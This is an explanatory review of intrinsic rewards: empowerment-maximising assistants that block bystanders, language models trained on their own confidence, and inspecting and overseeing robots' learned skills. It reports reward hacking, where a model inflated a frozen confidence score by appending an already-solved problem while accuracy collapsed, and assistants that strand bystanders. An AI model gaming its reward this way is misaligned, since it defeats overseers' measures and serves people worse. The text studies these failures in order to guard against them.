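Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence its future. Klyubin and colleagues defined it in 2005 as the largest possible mutual information between the agent's next $H$ actions and the state it reaches:

$$\mathcal{E}_H(s) = \max_{p(a_0,\dots,a_{H-1})} I(A_0,\dots,A_{H-1};\, S_H \mid S_0 = s)$$

If the outcome of every action is certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the agent could reach in $H$ steps. An agent rewarded for empowerment should stay out of dead ends and hold on to useful tools. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two agents locked in separate rooms, one of which has a key. The agent with the key is more empowered, even if it never opens the door. An agent can therefore earn the reward without doing anything useful, by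 taking up a good position and staying there.

A good position for one agent can be a bad one for another. Suppose a robot and a person share a room of three by three tiles. On each step, each can move one tile north, south, east or west, or stay put, but they can't stand on the same tile. The person is on the middle tile of the south side. The table shows how many tiles each could be on after two steps if the other doesn't move.

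| Robot's position | Robot's options | Person's options |
|---|---|---|
| North-west corner | 6 | 7 |
| Centre | 8 | 5 |

Moving to the centre raises the robot's empowerment from $\log 6$ (1.79) to $\log 8$ (2.08). The person's falls from $\log 7$ (1.95) to $\log 5$ (1.61), because the robot now occupies one tile and blocks the way to another. No other tile gives the robot as many options, and its reward doesn't include the person's options, so training would send it to the centre and keep it there. The same conflict arises over anything two parties can't both have, such as a doorway or the only key.

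Yang and colleagues tested a related case, in which an assistant maximises its user's empowerment rather than its own. They placed a user, a bystander and the assistant in 5 × 5 grids with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walked to a goal, which then reappeared elsewhere. The experimenters measured the bystander's empowerment over three steps, using the actions people actually took instead of the maximum in the formula. They compared the result with the bystander's empowerment when the assistant acted at random.

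They generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. When the assistant maximised empowerment, the bystander lost empowerment in 43% of layouts if the assistant could only push boxes, 56% if it could also pull them, 31% if it could move any box from anywhere, and 27% if it could also freeze the bystander for three steps. When the assistant instead tried to infer the user's goal and help with it, the figures were 49%, 61%, 58% and 96%. Maximising empowerment harmed the bystander less often in all four cases, and the difference was largest for the most powerful assistant.

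The assistants harmed bystanders in several ways. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and, since it couldn't pull them back, stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user never had reason to go there. The percentages show that an assistant can take away someone's options without being rewarded for it. They can't be used to predict how often a household robot would get in people's way, because these grids are small and crowded and the definition counts any loss of empowerment, however slight.

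One remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this on 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of the layouts and didn't change significantly in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. Someone also has to decide how much weight each person gets, because the mathematics doesn't determine it.

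### Language models that reward their own confidence

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To improve a model's mathematics, developers often have it write several solutions to a problem and reward those whose final answer matches an answer key. Answer keys are expensive to produce, so several groups have tried rewarding the model's own confidence instead.

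Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, use a measure called self-certainty. For a question $q$ and an answer $o$ of $|o|$ tokens, with a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, it is

$$\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{i=1}^{|o|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U \,\Vert\, p_i) = -\frac{1}{|o|\,|V|}\sum_{i=1}^{|o|}\sum_{j=1}^{|V|} \log\left(|V|\, p_i(j)\right)$$

Here $p_i(j)$ is the probability the model gives to token $j$ at position $i$, and $U$ gives every token the same probability. With a vocabulary of four tokens, a position scores 0 if all four are equally likely, 0.43 if one has a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, and 2.08 if one has 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. The score is the same whether the most likely token is right or wrong.

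The Intuitor method has a model write seven solutions to each problem and reinforces those with above-average self-certainty. Trained this way on 7,500 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, improved its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 test problems, from 54.4% to 61.2%. Training with an answer key brought it to 63.6%. On a programming test, which neither version had practised, Intuitor raised accuracy from 9.3% to 15.3%, while the version trained with the key scored 8.5%.

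The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B improved from 9.0% to 53.0% on MATH500, but much of the gain probably came from learning to respond coherently at all. Before training, the model mostly produced repetitive nonsense when given a chat-style prompt.

Zhao and colleagues also found that when a frozen copy of the original model measured the confidence, the model in training learned, after about 100 updates, to raise its score by adding a second, already solved problem to its answer. Its accuracy collapsed as its score rose, much as can happen with reward models trained on human answers. This didn't happen when the model in training scored itself, and training remained stable.

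### The later decline

Other experiments did not reproduce that stability. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on the same 7,500 problems with three confidence rewards, including self-certainty. They proved, under simplifying assumptions, that all three rewards reduce the entropy of the model's output and so have much the same effect. With self-certainty as the reward, accuracy on MATH500 changed as follows.

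| Model | Start | 20 updates | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4% | 58.3% | 52.6% | 49.6% | 45.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6% | 62.1% | 59.1% | 53.4% | 49.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.7% | 62.1% | 57.1% | 56.3% | 53.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math | 53.2% | 63.0% | 64.6% | 65.6% | 67.0% |

Here, Qwen2.5-3B ended up worse than it started, although Zhao and colleagues had trained it successfully with nearly the same settings. The Instruct version, which had already been trained to follow instructions, got worse from the beginning. Only the model trained on a large amount of mathematics kept improving.

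Even the early gains were mostly a matter of presentation. Zhang and colleagues sorted 496 answers from Qwen2.5-3B by whether they were correct and whether they used the required format. Correct answers in any format went from 291 at the start to 289 after 20 updates, while those in the right format rose from 260 to 288. After 40 updates only 261 answers were correct. (The paper's text gives 235, but its own breakdown adds up to 261.)

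They attribute the decline to overconfidence. As training continued, the models used fewer words such as "but", "wait" and "perhaps", which often come before a model rechecks an earlier step. On one problem, whose answer is $-13x+3$, Qwen3-1.7B found the answer before training but kept rechecking it until it ran out of space. After 80 updates with one of the other confidence rewards, it added up the $x$ terms wrongly, answered $-5x+3$ and stopped without checking.

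### Agreement as a reward

Another approach is to take the model's most common answer to a problem as the correct one and reward every solution that agrees with it. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out where this leads. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives its most common answer, and let $\beta$ be the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. If training fully optimised the reward at each round, the new probability would be

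$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

With $\beta = 1$, a model that starts at 40% would reach 64% after one round, 83% after two and 93% after three. Real training moves only part of this distance each round, but in the same direction. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct, so the model becomes more confident in whichever answer it already favored.

The experiments mostly supported this. He and his colleagues trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, and its preferred answer changed between right and wrong in only three cases. In larger runs they compared five confidence and agreement rewards, and accuracy eventually fell in nearly every setting they tried. The most stable setting lasted about 1,000 updates. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers too short, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average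 entropy led to repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict.

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) provides more direct evidence that wrong answers drive the collapse. When the most common answer served as the training target, the targets became less and less accurate before performance fell sharply. Removing the wrong targets kept training stable, but identifying them requires an answer key.

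Two papers from October 2026 propose further causes. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, blame the averaging in self-certainty, which lets very confident stretches of an answer hide doubtful ones. In two models trained with the ordinary reward, self-certainty kept rising while accuracy on validation problems fell to zero. Their method, SIF, sorts an answer's tokens by certainty and compares the answer with others at several points in that ranking. An answer earns a reward only if it beats at least three quarters of the others, each at enough of those points.

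On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, average accuracy across 12 benchmarks was 24.0% before training, 34.5% with Intuitor at its best point, and 39.2% at the end of training with SIF. Training with an answer key reached 36.1%. But on a Llama model, SIF ended at 26.2%, while training with the key reached 27.6%. The developers ran these tests themselves. A gain also doesn't prove that the reward measures correctness, since even random rewards can improve some models.

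Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, starts from a different observation by He and colleagues, that training was stable with up to 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. All the problems share the same network. A general tendency, such as a preference for a particular number, can therefore collect reward from every problem at once, while what the model learns about any single problem gets only a small share of the training. With more problems, that share shrinks and the general tendency has longer to take over. In Ding's simplified model, the collapse begins at about

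$$N_c \simeq \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\, G}$$

problems, where $\lambda$ is how strongly the shared tendency affects each answer, $\delta$ is the size of the random imbalance that starts it off, and $G$ is larger when the model is less sure at the outset. Doubling $\lambda$ cuts the safe number of problems to roughly a quarter. In a small network, removing the shared tendency prevented the collapse entirely. Ding has not tested this on a large language model, but the theory accounts for something the other explanations leave out, which is why a collapsing model may give the same answer to every problem.

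### Certainty is not diversity

Skill discovery also rewards a kind of certainty, but DIAYN gives no reward if every code produces the same behaviour. The agreement reward lacks this safeguard, so a model that answers "7" to every problem gets the maximum reward because it always agrees with itself. With questions $Q$ and answers $A$ in place of codes and states, the agreement reward lowers $H(A \mid Q)$, the uncertainty about the answer to a given question, but does nothing to maintain $H(A)$, the variety of answers overall. Ding added a bonus for that variety. It stopped the drift towards one uniform answer, but in the small network another shared tendency took over and accuracy still suffered.

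A language model also starts this training having learned from a vast amount of human writing, so its confidence often has some connection with the truth. Training can strengthen that connection for a while, which would explain why the model with the most mathematical knowledge benefited longest. A robot that learns skills from scratch starts with a random network, so its confidence has no connection with what people want.

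For language models, He and colleagues see more promise in checks that don't depend on the model's own confidence, such as running a program against tests or verifying a proof with software.

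## Inspecting a learned repertoire for useless and harmful skills

A robot's skills also need a check that doesn't depend on the reward that produced them. Someone has to run the skills and watch the robot. They can sample skills at random, count the places the robot reaches, score those places as safe or unsafe, and compare the average skill with the best one. No single step is enough, because a robot that never moves can still score as safe, and one that reaches many places may only be rolling across the floor.

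### Drawing skills and watching them

Hand-picked videos show what a repertoire can do but not what it usually does. The inspector should therefore draw codes from the same distribution that the training program used. With a short list of codes, it's possible to run them all, as Cui and colleagues did with their 100. With continuous codes, the size of the sample determines what the inspector might miss. If a share $p$ of the skills is bad, the chance that $n$ random skills include at least one bad one is

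$$1-(1-p)^n$$

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad skill, the inspector needs to watch 59 skills if one in twenty is bad, and 299 if one in a hundred is. At 20 seconds each, that takes about 20 minutes or 100 minutes. If all 59 look fine, probably fewer than 5% are bad, but a repertoire of a thousand could still contain dozens of harmful skills. Some runs should also start elsewhere in the room, since the starting point can change the path a skill takes.

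Watching the learned skills should come before counting faults or places reached, because a count only includes faults that somebody has already thought of. In *Do's and Don'ts*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated quadruped with METRA from camera images and found that it mostly learned to get around by rolling. Rolling carries the robot a long way, so it would score full marks on a count of places reached. Once someone has seen the problem, they can write a rule to detect it. For Half-Cheetah, Luan and colleagues counted the runner as flipped whenever its pitch (forward or backward tilt) passed 90 degrees, though the same rule would miss a quadruped rolling sideways.

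### Counting what they reach

Luan and colleagues measure coverage by dividing the floor into squares one simulator unit wide and counting the squares that the skills visit. For Half-Cheetah, which moves along a line, they count one-unit segments instead.

For a legged robot, posture and speed may matter more than location. Cui and colleagues recorded nine readings, three each for linear velocity, angular velocity and the direction of gravity relative to the body. They divided the range of each reading into 50 bins, calculated the share of bins the skills filled, and averaged the nine shares. This needs only 450 bins, whereas counting every combination would need $50^9$, or about two million billion. But it doesn't measure combinations, so a robot that leans only while standing still and runs only while upright can fill the same bins as one that also leans while running.

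By this count their final method, which uses a separate guessing network for each group of readings, covered 58.7%. The best version with a single network covered 49.6%. (The 18.3% improvement that the paper announces is the ratio between these figures, and the difference is 9.1 percentage points.)

Neither count distinguishes a good place from a bad one, so a robot can raise its coverage by exploring a hazard.

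### Scoring safe and unsafe cells

Safe state coverage, which Luan and colleagues took from Kim and colleagues, corrects for this by adding 1 for each safe cell the skills visit and subtracting 1 for each unsafe one. If the skills visit $N_s$ safe cells and $N_u$ unsafe ones, the score is

$$C = N_s - N_u$$

The safe state ratio is the share of visited cells that are safe:

$$R = \frac{N_s}{N_s + N_u}$$

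Suppose three robots practise in a hall where some of the floor is fragile.

| Repertoire | Safe cells | Unsafe cells | Safe state coverage | Safe state ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stands near the start | 4 | 0 | +4 | 100% |
| Explores carefully | 60 | 5 | +55 | 92% |
| Runs everywhere | 300 | 100 | +200 | 75% |

The third robot has the highest coverage score even though it enters twenty times as many unsafe cells as the second, because its 300 safe cells outweigh them. The first robot has the highest ratio but does almost nothing. An owner who cares about the floor would probably choose the second robot, which ranks first on neither measure, so both numbers are necessary. Together they also give the number of cells visited, $N_s + N_u = C/(2R-1)$, unless $R$ is one half.

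Subtracting 1 for each unsafe cell assumes that entering one is as bad as reaching a safe cell is good. The mathematics does not determine this weight. If the penalty were 4 instead, the third robot would score −100 and the second +40.

Both measures count a cell once, no matter how many skills enter it or how long they stay. If one skill in a hundred crosses the fragile floor, the repertoire gets the same score as if all hundred crossed it at the same place. An inspector who plans to use the skills one at a time should also record what share of them enter at least one unsafe cell.

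### What the unguided methods scored

Luan and colleagues trained agents with DIAYN, LSD and METRA, without any human information, and scored them under several rules. Each entry below gives the average safe state coverage over five training runs, with the safe state ratio in brackets.

| Task | What counts as unsafe | DIAYN | LSD | METRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant North | Anywhere outside a quarter of the plane that opens to the north | −4.2 (0%) | −1,056.8 (18.3%) | −1,425.8 (20.4%) |
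| Ant Range | Anywhere outside a circle of radius 20 | +4.2 (0%) | −916.8 (36.4%) | −1,247.4 (23.9%) |
| Ant Hole | Four circles of radius 12 | +4.2 (100%) | +933.2 (69.0%) | +1,179.0 (74.7%) |
| Half-Cheetah Right | Anywhere left of the start | 0.0 (50.0%) | −51.0 (28.5%) | −8.4 (48.0%) |
| Half-Cheetah Not-Flip | Tilting more than 90 degrees | +8.8 (75.2%) | +71.2 (76.1%) | +187.2 (89.2%) |

On Ant North, DIAYN has by far the best of the three scores, but only because its robot hardly moved. It visited about four cells. The robot starts at the very tip of the permitted wedge, so where it stood decided whether those cells counted as safe. On Ant Hole, where the start is well away from the circles, the same lack of movement earned a perfect ratio. (The DIAYN entries for Ant Range can't both be right. The robot starts inside the safe circle, so the 0% is probably a mistake.)

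METRA's training takes no account of the rule, and the robot did much the same thing on Ant North and Ant Hole, even though its scores of −1,425.8 and +1,179.0 look like results from a terrible repertoire and an excellent one. Calculating back from the averages gives roughly 2,400 visited cells under each of the three Ant rules, of which about 1,900 were unsafe under the North rule and about 600 under the Hole rule.

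The North rule forbids three quarters of the plane, however far the robot runs. But the four circles cover only about 1,800 cells in total, so a robot that runs beyond them keeps adding safe cells. Even the ratio can therefore overstate a fast robot's safety, because a skill that goes straight through a circle and then covers a hundred units of open floor still looks mostly safe.

"Unsafe" also means something different in the two tasks. Nothing south of the start in Ant North would hurt the robot or anyone else. Luan and colleagues describe the task as guidance about direction, and a low score means the robot went the wrong way. METRA's ratio of 20.4% is close to the 25% that a robot running equally in all directions would get. On Half-Cheetah Right, where half the line is forbidden, its ratio was 48%. These results are good evidence that unguided skills don't follow a preference nobody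 has expressed, but they can't show that the skills are dangerous.

Ant Hole is closer to a test of danger, but METRA's positive total there hides how often its skills entered unsafe areas. They entered about 600 cells inside the circles, which evidently did not stop the robot. If each unsafe cell subtracted three times what a safe cell adds, METRA's score would fall slightly below zero. If each subtracted 100, as an unsafe step does in the hazard room of Safety Gymnasium, the total would be around −59,000.

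Under the Not-Flip rule, about 11% of METRA's cells and 24% of LSD's were unsafe. These percentages are a better guide to how common flipping is than the much larger negative scores on Ant North.

A score is also hard to interpret without a comparison. In another test, a simulated car drove among randomly placed hazards, and only 28.3% of the cells that METRA's skills visited were safe. But when Luan and colleagues trained a version using the exact hazard rule, it reached only 37.0%, so much of the low score must come from the room or from how hard the car is to steer. On Ant North, by contrast, the version with the exact rule reached 92.6%, so the robot could clearly go north.

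### Comparing the average skill with the best one

A repertoire can contain one excellent skill and many bad ones, so reporting only the best skill can hide the bad ones. Even if only a quarter of the skills are good, ten random draws will include at least one good skill 94% of the time.

Luan and colleagues reported both figures for Ant, using a reward they applied only after training. At each of the 200 steps, the robot received 1 for staying alive, plus its forward or sideways velocity, whichever was larger. Each step in a forbidden area subtracted 20.

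| Method | North, average | North, best | Hole, average | Hole, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAYN | −2,833 | +215 | +210 | +244 |
| LSD | −2,017 | +1,055 | −34 | +1,112 |
| METRA | −1,897 | +1,249 | +224 | +1,193 |

On Ant Hole, METRA and DIAYN have nearly the same average score, although their skills behave very differently. DIAYN's skills earned almost nothing beyond the 200 points for staying alive, and its best skill scored barely more than its average, which is typical of a repertoire that only holds poses. METRA's best skill scored nearly a thousand points more than its average, because some of its skills ran quickly across open floor while others ran through the circles.

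The North column also shows a weakness in counting cells. DIAYN's average of −2,833 implies about 152 forbidden steps out of 200, so the robot spent roughly a quarter of its time inside the permitted wedge, yet its safe state ratio was 0%. One-unit squares are apparently too coarse to describe a robot that stands at the tip of the wedge. An inspector should make the cells small compared with both the hazards and the robot's movements, or count time steps as well.

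The average quality of the skills matters even if a user keeps only the best one, because trying every skill takes time and, on a real robot, means running the harmful ones too. In *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025) trained a real Unitree A1 to use about 512 distinct skills and then looked for skills that still worked when a leg was damaged. They could run the whole repertoire in simulation, but this was impractical on the real robot, so there they used a search program that chose each trial based on the results of earlier ones and stopped after eight. A search like this can find a good skill quickly, but it leaves most of the repertoire uninspected.

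### How much of the behaviour is relevant

Safe behaviour can still be useless. In an experiment on choosing clips for labelling, Hussonnois and colleagues listed four relevant tasks for each robot, such as hopping forwards, and had a simulated annotator label each 25-step clip as one of the tasks or as irrelevant. With random sampling, the annotator labelled only 15% of the Quadruped's clips and 2% of the one-legged Hopper's as relevant.

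The annotator first finds the task that best fits the clip. If $r_t$ is that task's reward at each step, $H$ the number of steps and $\tau$ a threshold set for the task, it labels the clip as relevant with probability

$$\min\left(\frac{1}{H\tau}\sum_{t=1}^{H} r_t,\; 1\right)$$

With a threshold of 0.6, for example, a clip whose reward averages 0.3 has an even chance of counting as relevant. Some clips labelled irrelevant may therefore show partly successful attempts at a listed task, and others may show something useful that wasn't on the list, such as turning round. So the 2% for the Hopper doesn't mean that the other 98% of its behaviour was worthless. It also doesn't measure how much was harmful, because the annotator puts a robot that rests quietly in the same category as one that slams into the floor.

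The clips also came from the robot's stored experience during training, which includes its early, clumsy attempts. But this training rewarded relevant behaviour once labels began to arrive, so a robot with no guidance might have done worse. Because these effects work in opposite directions, the percentages are best read as a warning that relevant behaviour can be rare. The Hopper's figure may be so low partly because its episodes don't end when it falls.

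A human inspector might be more lenient than the simulated annotator. When Hussonnois and colleagues labelled paths in the 2D room themselves, they disagreed with it 30% of the time, often accepting paths it had rejected for ending just outside a target area.

With only 2% of clips relevant, a random sample of 1,400 would contain about 28 relevant ones, or seven for each task. Hussonnois and colleagues therefore used a network to pick out clips that looked relevant, which raised the share of relevant clips above 50% for every robot. This makes sense for training the robot but not for inspecting its repertoire, because the selected clips no longer represent the whole.

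### What happened on real robots

A fall that does no harm in a simulator can break a real robot's leg or motor. Cathomen, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *Divide, Discover, Deploy*, write that the behaviours learned by many unguided methods tend to be overly aggressive or unsafe. They blame the intrinsic reward but give no failure rate. They also mention an earlier quadruped that trained directly on the hardware with a version of DADS and learned only simple walking, with unwanted quirks in its movements.

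Cathomen and colleagues trained their skills in simulation, with penalties for high joint torques and speeds and for exceeding the joint limits, before running them on a quadruped robot. They also added a separate reward for a stable posture, such as standing still, to give the robot a safe behaviour to fall back on. An operator could adjust this reward's influence while the robot was running.

Grillotti and colleagues trained their A1 robot directly on the hardware, without a simulator, using five hours of its own experience. They regarded falling as a skill that could damage the robot and used a hand-written rule to keep it upright. People still had to bring the robot back whenever it left the training area. The researchers also rewarded it for moving forwards, but the finished repertoire still included skills in which it barely moved.

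A less visible fault was that some skills used similar gaits and relied on the same legs. Damage to one leg could therefore spoil several skills at once, which matters if a varied repertoire is meant to provide backups when something breaks. An inspector can test for this in simulation by disabling one joint at a time and counting how many skills still work.

Cui and colleagues ran their skills on a real A1 after training with the six penalties described earlier. During training they also varied the ground friction and the robot's mass and motor strength, and gave it random pushes. They report that the skills worked reliably on the robot, but they don't say how many of the 100 they tried or how often it fell.

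All three teams added safeguards before or during training, so we can't tell from their robots how often skills learned without any safeguards would damage the hardware. Judging by the safeguards, experienced engineers expected falls, collisions, excessive torque and joints pushed past their limits. An inspector could estimate the rate of damage more cheaply in simulation than on a real robot, by training without the penalties and logging how often each skill exceeds the real robot's limits. The estimate would depend on how accurately the simulator models impacts and motors.

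One fault appears only when somebody changes the skill while the robot is moving. Cathomen and colleagues found that agents trained with a single skill code per episode tended to continue their first behaviour after the code changed. They suspect that the agent infers its skill from its current state and ignores the new code. A robot heading for a staircase might therefore keep walking after an operator selects "stand still". Drawing new codes several times within each training episode made the robot respond to the change. An inspection should include runs in which the code changes halfway, especially from a fast skill to one meant to stop the robot.

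## Deciding whether people have to be involved

Finding bad skills in a repertoire doesn't settle what to do about them. A team could delete them, write a rule and train again, or have people judge the robot's behaviour while it learns. In 2023 Hussonnois and colleagues argued for the last option. Their case, together with the additions they made in 2025, comes down to four premises:

1. A reward for diversity is indifferent to harm, since it stays the same if safe and harmful states swap labels.
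2. If a repertoire is to favour wanted behaviour reliably, the difference between wanted and unwanted behaviour must come from somewhere else.
3. People can often recognise bad behaviour that they could not have described in advance.
4. Some hazards become apparent only after training has started.

Premises 1 and 2 support using human information of any kind, at any time. A person could satisfy them by writing a rule about a forbidden area before training, or by watching the finished skills and deleting the bad ones. The word "reliably" is needed because a robot sometimes avoids harm by luck.

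Premise 3 is a reason to prefer people's judgements to written rules. For example, anyone watching a video can see the fault in the quadruped that Kim and colleagues found rolling across the floor, but few people would think to forbid rolling beforehand. The premise doesn't hold for every fault. A motor that strains slightly too hard looks normal on video, but a one-line limit on torque detects it immediately.

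The case for feedback during training depends mostly on premise 4, the only one about timing. Even if that premise holds, a team could wait until training ends, write a rule against the new hazard and start again. Feedback during training is better when each run is expensive or when each correction exposes another fault. For example, a quadruped that can no longer roll might drag itself along on its knees, and stopping that would take a third run.

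### Deleting bad skills afterwards

Filtering requires no change to the training program. People judge finished skills, which are easier to assess than half-learned ones. Two owners with different needs can also filter the same set of skills differently.

The time a team needs to find good skills by watching candidates depends on how common good skills are. Suppose the team wants 20 good skills and needs 20 seconds to watch each candidate. If a quarter of the candidates are good, the team has to watch about 80, which takes about 27 minutes. If only 2% are good, it has to watch about 1,000, which takes about five and a half hours.

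The robot also spends much of its practice on skills that the team will delete. In 2025, Hussonnois and colleagues gave this as one of their main reasons for guiding the agent during training. The waste is probably smaller than the share of deleted skills suggests, because all the skills use one network, and a robot that practises running in a useless direction still learns to balance. Hussonnois and colleagues' own method also begins with a period of unguided practice, because the agent learns little from a comparison of two clumsy early movements. In a simulator, it is easier to run more practice than to find people with time to guide it.

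A more serious problem is that a filter can only choose among skills the agent has learned. In the earlier example of the tiled floor, the skill for going east ran straight through the hazard because a detour earned less reward. Deleting that skill leaves the robot without a safe way to go east, and further training on the same reward won't produce one. A controller that switches between skills might piece together a detour, but someone would have to tell it where the hazard is. Filtering therefore works best when the bad skills are scattered among good ones that can replace them, and works badly when the faulty behaviour earns more reward.

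Filtering also comes too late to prevent damage during training. This hardly matters in a simulator, but it can rule out filtering on a real robot. Preference comparisons have the same weakness, because people compare clips of what the robot has already done.

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested a way to prevent harmful actions. They defined one outcome in each of three Atari games as a catastrophe, such as moving the paddle too near the bottom of the screen in Pong. For four and a half hours, a person watched a slowed-down game and replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one before it took effect. A classifier trained on the person's decisions then took over.

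With oversight, the agent caused no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, where the dangers were more varied, blocking cut the death rate from one per 200 frames to one per 10,000. Agents without oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game.

Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that received a penalty for each catastrophe but whose actions nobody blocked. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the best possible score, yet these agents never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this happened because the agent's network gradually forgot how bad catastrophes were once it stopped encountering them, and had to relearn this by causing more.

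These agents were learning to win games, but the first accident is the same problem for agents that discover skills. The possibility of damage is therefore a good reason to use blocking or simulation rather than rely on filtering, but it is not a reason to use preference comparisons. Blocking is limited by the human time it requires. Saunders and colleagues estimated that their method would need years of human time for some other Atari games.

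### Using harmful skills as negative examples

Another objection is that harmful skills are worth having, because an agent can learn from them what to avoid. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (Quessy, Richardson and East, 2025) applies this idea to a type of agent that learns from recordings before it acts. Some recordings show how to reach a goal, and others show violations of a constraint, so that the agent can learn where the limits are. Engineers usually produce both kinds of recording by writing a controller for each task or by steering the robot themselves.

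Quessy and colleagues got these recordings from skill discovery instead. A simulated point robot had to reach a goal on the far side of a block without touching the block. They trained four skills for four million steps using state marginal matching, a relative of DIAYN that also rewards an agent for matching how often it visits each state to a chosen distribution. One of the skills reached the goal, and they took 100 successful recordings from it. For the 100 violations, they started the robot at random positions and kept runs from all four skills in which it hit the block.

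A second agent then learned from the 200 recordings to predict the effects of its actions and which states were safe, and used these predictions to plan. At first it learned more slowly than an agent trained on recordings from a hand-written controller, partly because the skill that reached the goal had trouble stopping there, but after 50 practice episodes it had learned a larger safe region. Quessy and colleagues credit the variety of the recordings and expect this variety to make exploration safer. The evidence is indirect, since it comes from maps of the states the agent had learned to treat as safe.

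So harmful behaviour can be useful, but the experiment still needed information from people. The program couldn't have sorted the recordings without a function, written by people, that detected whether the robot was touching the block. The target for the skills was based on distance from the goal. Quessy and colleagues also had to add a penalty for touching the block and a bonus for reaching the goal, because otherwise the robot got stuck on the block.

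A team can also keep a clip of a robot falling downstairs as a negative example and delete the skill that produced it, so the team doesn't have to leave harmful skills where a controller could select them. The method may not suit large numbers of skills, because training took too long to reach a useful result when Quessy and colleagues tried 16 and 64.

### Losing skills that a later task needs

Guidance reflects what people want at the time they give it. If they teach a robot never to flip, it won't have that skill if someone later wants it. People may not notice the loss, because inspecting the robot shows only the skills it has.

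An agent can also become so cautious that it learns almost nothing. In separate experiments, Quessy and colleagues varied the number of recordings the planning agent received. On the simplest task, it often failed to reach the goal when it had fewer than 125 recordings. Each failure shrank the region it considered safe, until it treated every move as dangerous and stayed at the start. When they let the agent discard its most recent 25 episodes after a run of failures, it could learn the same task from as few as 25 recordings.

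The 2025 experiments of Hussonnois and colleagues provide some evidence on how much guidance reduces performance in later tasks. Their method, Human-aligned Skill Discovery (HaSD), adds a reward learned from preference comparisons to LSD's reward for distance. They compared it with SMERL, which first learns to score well on a reward and then varies only the behaviour that already scores well. One version of SMERL received the exact reward the experimenters had written, and another learned it from comparisons. After training, a controller with no information about the hazards used each repertoire to try to reach 1,000 random goals in the 2D room.

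| Method | Human information | Goals reached | Average hazard cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSD | None | 99.5% | 12.0 |
| HaSD | Comparisons | 98.5% | 6.7 |
| SMERL | Exact reward | 75.6% | 9.5 |
| SMERL | Comparisons | 68.9% | 3.9 |

HaSD reached nearly as many goals as LSD at little more than half the cost, so guidance doesn't have to remove many useful skills. Both versions of SMERL did much worse, and one of them had the exact reward, so mistakes in the comparisons can't be the main reason. Hussonnois and colleagues suggest that SMERL covers less of the room because it puts the reward before variety.

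However, the test could not have detected the loss described in the objection, because every start and goal lay outside the hazards and no task required entering one. A robot that had learned to stay out of a flooded cellar would have passed the test, but it would have been useless to an owner who wanted it to fetch something from there.

A rule that is too strict is easier to correct than one that is too loose. People can relax a strict rule and train the robot further, but they can't undo an injury. This favours strict guidance where the possible harm is serious and loose guidance where a bad skill would merely look odd. Hussonnois and colleagues built a version of their method in which the user sets the weight of the human preferences after training, and setting it to zero gives skills much like LSD's. Users can therefore change their minds, but the robot keeps the skills that people objected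 to.

### Learning beyond the users' purposes

The remaining objection concerns robots that keep learning after they leave the laboratory. In this kind of training, called open-ended learning, a robot sets its own goals and keeps adding skills. Its users can't foresee everything they will want, so perhaps they should let it depart somewhat from their purposes.

*Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody can align a robot fully with human values, although its title seems to promise a defence of the view above. The paper gives four reasons. It is unclear who has the authority to choose the values. A short list of values is vague, while a long one may contain conflicts. Values change over time. And engineers may be unable to encode them in all their complexity.

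Incidents will therefore continue after a team has taken every available precaution, and even a closely aligned robot may occasionally do something intolerable. The paper's question is when the remaining risk becomes acceptable, and it sets three conditions:

- The risk is limited, which means there are credible bounds on the harm, taking into account who is exposed, how long the effects last and whether people can reverse them.
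- The risk is justified, which depends partly on who bears it and whether they had a say.
- The assessment is modifiable, so that people can revise it when circumstances change.

Van Lier and colleagues say that misalignment doesn't become acceptable just because it is inevitable. If a team can't credibly limit the risk, it shouldn't deploy the robot. None of this justifies a robot ignoring its users.

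The paper does support some freedom in what a robot learns, because people often have to discover by trial and error how it can help them. It proposes that this discovery happen in stages. Developers first test what the robot can do, and a group of experts decides which settings suit it. An organisation such as a museum or hospital then tries it out, gradually widening the area where it operates and phasing out behaviour that people don't want. These stages produce an "authorized envelope" of permissible behaviours, which limits what the robot can learn when it moves into a private home.

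The paper proposes this approach without experiments and does not specify who would oversee the stages. The proposal would still require more human judgement than most of the methods covered so far, because people would keep assessing the robot after its initial training.

Related research tries to keep open-ended learning relevant to users without giving the robot a fixed list of tasks. *The Autonomy-Alignment Problem in Open-Ended Learning Robots* (2024) proposes giving the robot a purpose, meaning what people want it to learn, do or avoid, whatever the setting. The paper divides the problem into four parts: matching the robot's purposes to people's, settling conflicts between purposes, turning an abstract purpose into concrete goals, and learning to achieve them.

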